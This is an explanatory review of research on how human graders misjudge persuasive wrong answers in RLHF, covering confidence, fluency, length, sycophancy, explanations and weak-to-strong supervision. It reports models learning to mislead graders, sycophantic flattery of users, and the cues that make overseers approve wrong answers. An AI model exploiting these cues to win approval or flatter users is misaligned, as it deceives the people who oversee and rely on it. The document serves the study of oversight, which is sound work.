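# Systematic Human Error in Judging Persuasive Wrong Answers, and Its Cost for Weak-to-Strong Learning

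## Two kinds of grading error and the weak-to-strong problem

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn much of their behaviour from human judgement. People called graders read a model's answers and decide whether each is correct, or which of two is better. Developers then train the model on those decisions. Graders make mistakes, and they make many on hard questions. Systematic human error consists of the mistakes that follow a pattern, so they can be predicted from an answer's features. A particularly concerning pattern is that graders tend to favour wrong answers that sound right because they are confident, fluent or agreeable.

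This is an AI safety problem because some models now do work that their graders cannot easily check. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell by reading it whether it will run. Somebody could in principle establish how good the code is, but these graders cannot see it. The agenda lists limited attention, prior opinions, flawed reasoning and cognitive biases as reasons their errors would lean in one direction instead of being random.

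### How verdicts become training labels

A label is the verdict attached to an item in a training set, such as "correct" beside an answer to a physics question. In direct fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on labelled examples until its outputs match the labels. The model may then mark answers as a grader would. If developers instead train it to copy only the answers graders approved, it learns to write what graders approve. Neither procedure distinguishes mistaken labels from accurate ones.

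Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a second model between the grader and the system in training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, usually by showing a grader two answers to the same request and asking for the better one, and use the choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The standard version assumes that the chance of a grader preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

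P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Graders are expected to pick each answer half the time if the scores are equal, and to pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time if it leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices graders actually made. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the language model produce high-scoring kinds of answers more often.

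Other methods take fewer steps. In rejection sampling, the model writes perhaps ten to thirty answers to each request, the reward model ranks them, and developers fine-tune the model on only the top-ranked ones. Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly to widen the gap in probability between the answer a grader chose and the one they rejected. All of these methods can start from the same human choices, and Lambert warns that a chosen answer need not be correct. The grader may have been choosing between two wrong answers.

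### Gold labels and grading near chance

To measure how often graders err, researchers need a verdict they can treat as true, called a gold label. For questions about long reading passages, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used answers that three to five people had settled on with no time limit. For programming problems, they counted an answer as correct if it passed every unit test in a set that averaged 34. Each test runs the program on a given input and checks the output. The graders in the experiment had three minutes for a question and ten for a program. Gold labels can also be wrong, since careful readers share blind spots and test suites have gaps, but they take far more effort to produce than the graders' verdicts.

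Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: the gold label, the rating that a hurried person gives, and the automatic score that replaces that person's rating during training because human time is too expensive. The automatic score has the same weaknesses as the human ratings it is meant to predict. For example, if graders fall for rhetoric, a reward model that predicts their choices well will give rhetoric a high score.

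The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that graders judge correct, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that they reject. False positives get most of the attention in this field because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for producing more like it.

Both rates can be very high. On two-option reading questions, where guessing would be wrong half the time, Wen and colleagues' graders were wrong in 41% to 59% of cases, depending on the version of the experiment. The graders were native English speakers with experience of such questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Near-chance supervision means training on labels only slightly more accurate than guesses, and experienced people working under time pressure can evidently be that inaccurate or worse.

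### Noise, bias and persuasiveness

The simplest model of a fallible grader is a perfect grader whose labels are sometimes flipped at random. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) formally defines this as random classification noise, in which each label is flipped with the same probability η, below one half, whatever the item contains. With two possible labels, this amounts to what the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls symmetric noise, the usual name in machine learning.

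Real graders rarely err like this. Their error is systematic when features of the item predict it, and plenty of systematic error has nothing to do with persuasion. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which gets more wrong diagnoses than a clear one. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people checking a program wrote 2.4 simple tests on average and left out awkward inputs such as very large numbers, so they will tend to pass a program that breaks only on large numbers. Persuasion-correlated error is a narrower kind, in which the features that predict the mistake are the ones that make an answer sound right, whether or not it is.

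Bias and noise differ in another respect, which decides whether more graders would help. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, writes a judge's estimate of quality as a sum, measured in log-odds (a scale on which zero stands for even odds):

estimate = true quality + bias from the item's features + noise

A judge's bias recurs whenever the same features appear, while noise varies from one judgement to the next. Averaging the verdicts of many judges therefore reduces noise but not the bias they share. In Arbuzov's worked case, twelve judges with similar training have biases that correlate at 0.9. Averaging their verdicts cuts noise to 0.29 of one judge's, but reduces bias only about as well as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. If fluent writing sways most people, adding graders will mainly make people more confident in the same mistake.

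The same equation implies that even pure noise seldom produces symmetric errors. Noise of a given size is more likely to flip the verdict on a borderline answer than on an obvious one, so the error rate rises with difficulty. Noise centred on zero cannot make a judge wrong more than half the time on any kind of answer, but bias can. A grader with a strong enough preference for confident prose will misjudge most wrong answers written that way.

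Two hypothetical graders show how much an accuracy figure can leave out. Both judge the same 100 answers, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. The erratic grader has a 45% chance of misjudging any answer, whether it is correct or wrong (symmetric noise). The swayed grader considers only how persuasive an answer sounds, not whether it is correct, and approves 75% of the persuasive answers and 15% of the plain ones.

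| Kind of answer | How many | Erratic grader right on | Swayed grader right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and persuasive | 40 | 22 | 30 |
| Correct but plain | 20 | 11 | 3 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| Wrong and plain | 20 | 11 | 17 |
| All answers | 100 | 55 | 55 |

Both graders are right on 55 of the 100 answers. Both approve 51 answers, with a false positive rate of 45% (18 of the 40 wrong answers) and a false negative rate of 45% (27 of the 60 correct ones). An auditor who had all the gold labels but no record of how the answers sounded could not use these totals to tell the two graders apart. The swayed grader knows nothing about correctness, and scores five points above chance only because persuasive answers in this batch happen to be correct more often than plain ones.

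According to *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, labels stay informative only if the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than one for every kind of item. Agreement with the truth on average does not guarantee this. The erratic grader meets the condition, since the two rates add up to 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 on both persuasive and plain answers. The swayed grader fails it, with 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 on persuasive answers and 0.15 + 0.85 = 1 on plain ones. Among answers that are equally persuasive, the swayed grader's verdict therefore adds no information about which are correct.

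Judging answers by how they sound can be reasonable. As AISI points out, people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone and confidence without being experts themselves, and this works as long as confident answers are more often right. But suppose a model rewrites the 20 plain wrong answers in a persuasive style without changing their content. The swayed grader now approves 15 of them instead of 3, which raises the false positive rate from 45% to 75%. The erratic grader's rate doesn't change.

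Training on approval exerts this kind of pressure and produces adversarially correlated error, which is error concentrated on the answers that a model is rewarded for producing. "Adversarial" doesn't imply intent here, and it differs from the word's usual sense in the theory of label noise. In the malicious classification noise that Diochnos describes, chance picks the items and an adversary then picks their labels. In RLHF, the grader's habits can stay fixed while training shifts the model's answers towards those the grader misjudges. A persuasion-correlated error may therefore do limited damage in a fixed set of answers but become adversarially correlated once a model trains against the person, or the reward model, that makes it.

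### Weak-to-strong learning

People who grade a more capable system are weak supervisors of a strong student. Nobody can yet test humans supervising a model that surpasses them at everything, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed substituting a small language model for the human and a large one for the superior AI. They fine-tuned the small model on gold labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the large model on gold labels to set a ceiling on its performance.

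The student could copy its supervisor, including the mistakes, because it is trained to match the supervisor's labels. The hope is that it will instead use abilities it already has. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code works, in which case the labels only need to draw out that representation rather than create it.

Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

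PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose a supervisor is right 55% of the time, like either grader in the table, and a strong model would reach 90% with gold labels. If the student trained on the supervisor's labels reaches 76%, it has closed 21 of the 35 points between those two accuracies, so its PGR is 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the accuracy reached with gold labels, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

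GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth. This is concerning because reward models in RLHF predict preferences. Later work shows that the score depends heavily on the method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. On chat preferences, the best of the established methods they tuned by hand reached a PGR of 0.23, while methods devised by a team of Claude agents reached 0.97. When they applied one of the agents' leading methods to a production-scale Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

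Burns and colleagues note that a small model's mistakes depend on the item and are harder to deal with than uniform noise, so their experiments do involve systematic error. But the analogy to human grading is imperfect, because these mistakes come from a lack of ability and may not resemble the ones people will make. A language model has also read a great deal of human writing, so it may reproduce human errors much more easily than another model's. Burns and colleagues accept that this could make their results look better than they would in the real case.

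PGR takes into account only the supervisor's accuracy, which is the same for the erratic and the swayed grader. Each grader's labels are 45% wrong, and the student never sees a gold label that would show where the errors are. But a capable student can presumably recognise persuasive writing, which gives it a rule that fits the swayed grader's labels and has no equivalent in the erratic grader's. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proved that supervisors with the same average error can differ in their value to students that respond linearly to their labels, but a language model trained on human verdicts is a much more complicated case. If two graders are equally accurate, does it matter for such a student which answers they get wrong?

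## How confidence, fluency, length and flattery sway human graders

Real graders are less extreme than the swayed grader, but researchers have repeatedly found that they lean towards answers that sound persuasive. When a person writes the answer, the cues that sway graders are useful because they normally take some knowledge or effort to produce. A language model can produce these cues as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

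Research on these cues measures whether people prefer an answer and whether they accept a wrong answer as right. Preference includes liking the answer more, trusting its source more or being willing to use it again. It matters in its own right because RLHF trains models on it, so graders' preference for flattery can shape a model even if the flattery doesn't mislead them. But people can like an answer and still notice its errors, so evidence of preference does not establish a higher false positive rate.

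### Confidence

People who don't know something tend to hedge, and people who are confidently wrong lose credibility when somebody finds out. So it makes sense to treat the more confident of two speakers as the better informed, a rule of thumb psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, found that people tended to prefer an overconfident financial adviser to a more moderate one. The heuristic fails when speakers face no penalty for being wrong, or when they sound equally sure of everything.

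*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of tone by changing individual words but not the argument. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture with a short moral scenario, a model's verdict on it and the model's step-by-step reasoning. In some versions, the researchers removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. The wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording.

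These averages seem to include reasoning with no planted error, since participants caught planted errors about 58% of the time. Confident wording may therefore have stopped participants from flagging some sound steps as well as some real errors, although its effect was largest where a step was missing. Tone made no detectable difference to how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the system, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect.

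A system can also mislead people by never expressing uncertainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI places it. Participants judged whether the AI had picked the right piece. Those who saw only its usual message accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell them from correct ones. In another version, the message described the chosen piece precisely, and the researchers added an expression of doubt to turns they knew were wrong. With this version, participants accepted 36% of wrong placements but still accepted 74% of correct ones.

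Part of that large improvement came from the precise description, and a real system doesn't have a list of its own mistakes. When the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which was only weakly related to its errors, participants still deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions.

Stated confidence affects belief in factual answers too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that an AI's answer was right. For all three models tested, the estimates rose as the explanation went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing an AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points but raised their confidence by much more. Also showing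 them the model's confidence widened that gap without significantly improving accuracy.

An older study found a larger effect of tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed five language models to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. For cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%.

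However, the instructions changed the answers' length and content as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. Park and colleagues avoided the content problem by changing single words, and found a much smaller effect in the same direction.

People also rely less on stated confidence once they can see a track record. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy influenced acceptance more than its stated confidence did. Graders who never learn whether their verdicts were right don't have that record.

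### Fluency

Fluency is the ease with which people can read and understand a text. In ordinary life it is a fair guide to truth, since people who understand a subject can usually explain it clearly, and true statements are often easy to take in because we have heard them before. But a text can also feel easy for reasons unrelated to its truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, printed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read, and participants were more likely to judge the easy ones true. Hosking and colleagues cite a similar effect in speech, where Lev-Ari and Keysar found that people consider non-native speakers less credible.

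Language models have made fluent writing a much weaker sign that an answer is true, because good prose can't help a grader choose between answers when nearly all of them read well. Hosking and colleagues found grammar and spelling mistakes in only about 1% of the answers they collected in 2023, so they dropped the category from their later experiments. Factual errors were far more common in the same answers.

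Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) recognised fewer errors as chatbot answers became more fluent and plausible. This finding concerns judgements of correctness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because a nearly right answer is hard to fault however it reads. Difficult language seems to matter less than fluent language. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study reported factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple words and 4.4% of those in technical language, not a significant difference. Other raters tended to give complex answers higher marks for quality, so complexity affected preference without clearly affecting judgements of fact.

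The form of supporting evidence can also change how much people trust an AI. Participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) checked AI answers with the help of a source document, passages retrieved from it, or supporting text written by a language model. Those given the model's text trusted the AI 0.97 standard deviations more than those given the document, and 0.82 more than those given the passages. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers. Fluency may not be the main reason, though, because text written by a model differs from a source document in more than readability.

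### One-sided and two-sided explanations

Explanations combine fluent writing with an argument for the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied their effect on people who cannot easily check the answer themselves. The participants were high school graduates who knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but generally not enough to solve the problems, which came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four correct and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every accurate judgement.

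There were five conditions with 25 people in each. Participants saw one of the following:

- the AI's answer alone;
- the answer with a reasoning trace, which is the working text the model generated before answering;
- the answer with a summary of that trace;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, written by another model that the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct;
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, giving reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

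The study's main measure is false trust, the share of approved answers that are wrong. The false positive rate divides the same mistakes by the number of wrong answers instead of the number of approved ones. The two measures moved in opposite directions in this study.

| What participants saw | Wrong answers approved (false positive rate) | Correct answers approved | Approved answers that were wrong (false trust) | Accurate judgements |
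|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 54.2% | 60.4% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of trace | 51.0% | 66.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.0% | 74.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 46.9% | 67.7% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

People who read a one-sided explanation approved more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, but they also approved many more correct ones. Their false trust was therefore lower even though their false positive rate was higher. Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust relative to no explanation, but in their own figures false trust was highest for the answer alone. The groups were also too small for the rise in the false positive rate, from 54.2% to 58.0%, to establish that one-sided explanations are worse than none.

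The comparison between one-sided and two-sided explanations is more convincing. Readers of one-sided explanations approved 58.0% of wrong answers, while readers of two-sided ones approved 46.9%. After allowing for differences between people and problems, the odds of approving a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided version (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). Two-sided explanations also led to more accurate judgements than the answer alone, but did not significantly reduce wrong approvals.

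False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong, which the researchers fixed at half the time. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people approved answers at the same rates as in the one-sided condition, 8% of the approved answers would be wrong, even though people would still approve 58% of the wrong answers they saw. False trust is the natural measure for a developer who wants to know what share of an approved training set is wrong. The false positive rate is more relevant when a model is learning which answers earn approval, because it is the chance that a wrong answer will be rewarded.

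How helpful participants found an explanation was a poor guide to how accurately they judged. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written it afterwards. That was the highest rate for any kind of explanation, and the rate for the actual reasoning traces was only 56.5%. When participants found a trace helpful, they approved 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% accurately. When they found it unhelpful, they approved 35.6% and judged 66.7% accurately. A developer who chose the kind of explanation people found most helpful would have picked the one-sided kind, which had the highest false positive rate.

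Explanations also increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. When shown neither, participants agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of correct ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot, and they attribute the higher agreement with wrong answers to this choice. Error rates on questions selected for difficulty, including the exam problems that Palod and colleagues used, may be much higher than those in ordinary grading.

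### Length

A long answer can include more evidence, and people who know little about a subject tend to run out of things to say. Length is therefore a reasonable sign of knowledge when writing takes effort, but a poor one when a system can add a paragraph of explanation to any answer, even a guess.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure an explanation sounded and how long it was. The shortest versions were bare statements of certainty with a median of nine words, and the longest were full explanations, with a median of 115 words for one of the models. The 179 participants believed answers more when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling which answers were right. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The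 researchers rotated the versions across participants, so differences between questions cannot easily explain the result. The models are now old, but the finding about readers does not depend on how capable the model is.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people accepted wrong answers least often when the explanation was of medium length. They asked 24 professionals to evaluate AI answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. For seven of the questions, the answer had a wrong conclusion attached to otherwise intact reasoning. They estimated that participants accepted about 75% of wrong answers when the text was short, 46% when it was of medium length and 69% when it was long. A medium-length explanation might give enough detail to expose a mistake without being so long that readers miss it.

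But the researchers sorted the answers by length afterwards instead of writing each one at three lengths. There were only seven wrong answers, so each length category contains two or three, and the medium ones may just have had more obvious mistakes. The study is a reason to doubt that longer answers are always more persuasive, but it is weak evidence that any particular length makes wrong answers easier to catch.

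People can also prefer longer answers. Kabir and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers written by people. According to Hosking and colleagues' summary, participants preferred ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time even though 52% of them contained errors, partly because they liked the verbose, chatty style. ChatGPT's answers were still preferred in only a minority of comparisons, and a chatty style involves more than length. Later work by Steyvers and colleagues separated length from certainty and confirmed that extra words can make people more likely to believe an answer without helping them judge it. In Hosking and colleagues' own study, raters liked longer answers only until repetition became a problem.

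### Flattery

A model's agreement or friendliness means little if the model has fitted its answer to the opinion a user has just expressed. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a term that covers agreeing with users, praising them and avoiding criticism even when criticism would help. Agreement is more informative when it comes from a person who has thought about the question independently, and friendliness can be a sign that a person has listened.

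Most of the evidence is about which answers people prefer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one using hypothetical conversations and one using live ones. Participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher.

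People can also penalise a model for resisting them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. The default version had no special instructions, and the others were instructed to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. On five-point scales, participants gave the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the default. In a separate test where a user repeatedly pushed an incorrect or alternative answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

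The ratings and the accuracy figures come from different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answer, so participants were not knowingly choosing wrong answers. The instructions also did not separate agreement from warmth, and people may simply have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed its disagreement.

Neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three benchmarks. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when answers became openly sycophantic. If raters generally behave this way, training on their approval will favour mild validation over extravagant praise, and mild validation is presumably harder to notice.

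According to Naveed and Fain, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that people's recorded preferences could favour answers that agreed with the user even when those answers were no more truthful. The newer experiments confirm this preference in live conversations but suggest that it stops growing well before flattery becomes extreme.

There is less evidence that flattery makes people accept false answers. In the most relevant experiment that Naveed and Fain cite, *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and colleagues (2026) found that a sycophantic assistant could make it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. It is also unclear how far such findings apply to paid graders, who often judge answers to someone else's question and may not feel flattered.

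Dislike of an answer can nevertheless affect how graders judge its facts. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers answers that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although the mismatch did not affect whether the facts were right. Graders might likewise give a pleasant answer higher marks for accuracy, but Hosking and colleagues did not test flattery.

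### When the cues lose their force

Explanations do not always change how confident people are or how much they rely on an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI, which came with an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty or no explanation. Their average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale in all three cases, and they reported relying on the AI to a similar degree. They were about a quarter of a point more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Both confidence and reliance were self-reported, however, and an explanation could affect which errors people catch without changing either.

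People who are confident in their own answers can also be less swayed by an AI. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, participants with above-median confidence in their initial answers became neither more accurate nor more overconfident after seeing the AI's answer.

Knowing the subject helps graders more than feeling sure does. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they could solve it. Those who said they knew the answer immediately had to give it before seeing the AI's. They judged the AI's answer accurately 80.0% of the time when they saw it alone and 76.9% of the time when it came with a one-sided explanation, so the explanation did not help them. Participants who said they could not solve the problem were accurate 46.7% of the time with the answer alone and 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, both close to guessing. These groups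 are small and rely on self-reports. Even among participants who said they knew the answer, about a third of the answers they approved after reading a one-sided explanation were wrong.

Scepticism can't replace subject knowledge when people judge an AI's answers. On the multiple-choice questions used by Steyvers and colleagues, most participants had no specialist knowledge, and they accepted the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the AI had been right in 39% of those cases.

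## Why checking an answer can strengthen trust in it

People who cannot judge an answer by reading it can still try to check it by searching the web, questioning the model or looking up its sources. Checking exposes mistakes if they know what a mistake would look like. But on unfamiliar subjects, people often assume the model is probably right and then look for reasons to agree with it.

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag. A grader makes the first kind by approving a false claim because the model made it, and the second by overlooking a bug because the model's summary of its code leaves it out. Confirmation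 bias is the more general tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias can lead a grader to believe an answer is right before checking it, and confirmation bias can then distort the check.

### Deferring instead of admitting ignorance

A grader who can't settle a question could decline to judge it, but people rarely decline once an AI has offered an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about visual details in films. The researchers chose details that their language model almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. In another,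 access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9.

Financial incentives helped only a little. When participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, those with AI answered 17% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for those without it. The last experiment was closer to grading because participants saw the AI's answer whether or not they wanted it. Without payment, they declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when there was no AI.

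People also defer on problems they could solve themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. Those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Participants solved 45.8% of the problems without a chatbot, but only 31.5% when one was available and wrong.

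In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Graders of hard questions rarely get this kind of feedback, since it requires a known correct answer to every question.

### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in these experiments had little chance to check what the AI told them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people a much better chance to check in *Confirmation Bias*. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers designed them so that nobody could find an answer by searching for the question's text.

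For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each option was correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and revised their estimates again. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). Half the participants also received research guidance, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

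Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who accepted every answer unread would have been right 75% of the time, so on average, about 16 hours of research per person did not improve on automatic agreement.

The guidance failed partly because many of its suggestions were poor. For each of the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, an expert judged whether the suggested research would help a non-expert find the right answer. Only 39% of the suggestions seemed likely to help, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

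Doing research made participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another could not answer a legal question from the sources and leaned towards GPT-4's answer because it was usually right.

Participants kept some ability to tell good answers from bad. By the end of their research, they had moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues estimate that participants raised their odds on the answer by a factor about twice as large when it was right. The guidance reduced this difference, because people who received it moved less far towards right answers than people who didn't, but just as far towards wrong ones.

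*Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, reports two further results. The last 39 participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and they too became more confident in wrong answers after research. Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

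This group was tiny, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, deference would produce the same pattern, because people who rely on the same model end up with similar scores. They also make similar mistakes, and adding more graders will not remove them.

### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the search would have found one if the answer were wrong. A surgeon who finds no problems in an answer about surgery therefore has strong evidence that it is right, while a layperson who finds none has very little.

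Suppose a grader is 75% confident in an answer, which is odds of 3 to 1. Their research turns up an apparent contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by how much more likely the finding is if the answer is right than if it is wrong:

odds after finding nothing = 3 × (0.95 / 0.80) ≈ 3.6, or 78% confidence

odds after finding a contradiction = 3 × (0.05 / 0.20) = 0.75, or 43% confidence

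For wrong answers, the grader finds nothing 80% of the time and a contradiction 20% of the time, so their average confidence falls from 75% to 71%. If the same grader overestimates their research and believes it would expose 80% of wrong answers, finding nothing raises their confidence to 93% and finding a contradiction lowers it to 16%. Their average confidence in wrong answers then rises from 75% to 78%, even though they found the same things.

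A grader who knew how informative their searches were might become more confident in a particular wrong answer after researching it, but would not become more confident in wrong answers on average. The rise in confidence that Recchia and colleagues found therefore suggests a bias. They attribute it to confirmation bias, and propose that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any claim in an answer. A wrong legal answer may describe a real rule accurately but misapply it, so looking up the rule would not reveal the mistake.

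Other explanations are possible. The study had only 12 wrong answers, so a few questions with misleading sources could have had a large effect. Participants may also have given GPT-4's track record too little weight at first, then relied on it more when their research was inconclusive.

### Questioning the model

Another way to check an answer is to question the model that gave it. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each discuss four questions with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and did not let them consult outside sources. The subjects were similar to those in the main experiment. The model's direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions, so always agreeing with it would again have scored 75%.

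Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation. Afterwards, those who had only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Those who had read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with conversation alone, but in an exploratory analysis it did help on questions the model got wrong. Showing people arguments for both options is similar to debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, but simpler.

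In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. In another 20, the model had supported the right answer this time. Both outcomes become less likely if a model's wrong answers are consistent with each other.

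These results are less encouraging than an earlier finding. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) found that people talking to a model outperformed both the model alone and people working unaided. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and the 2022 finding looked like evidence that an ordinary person could make good use of a model they couldn't fully trust.

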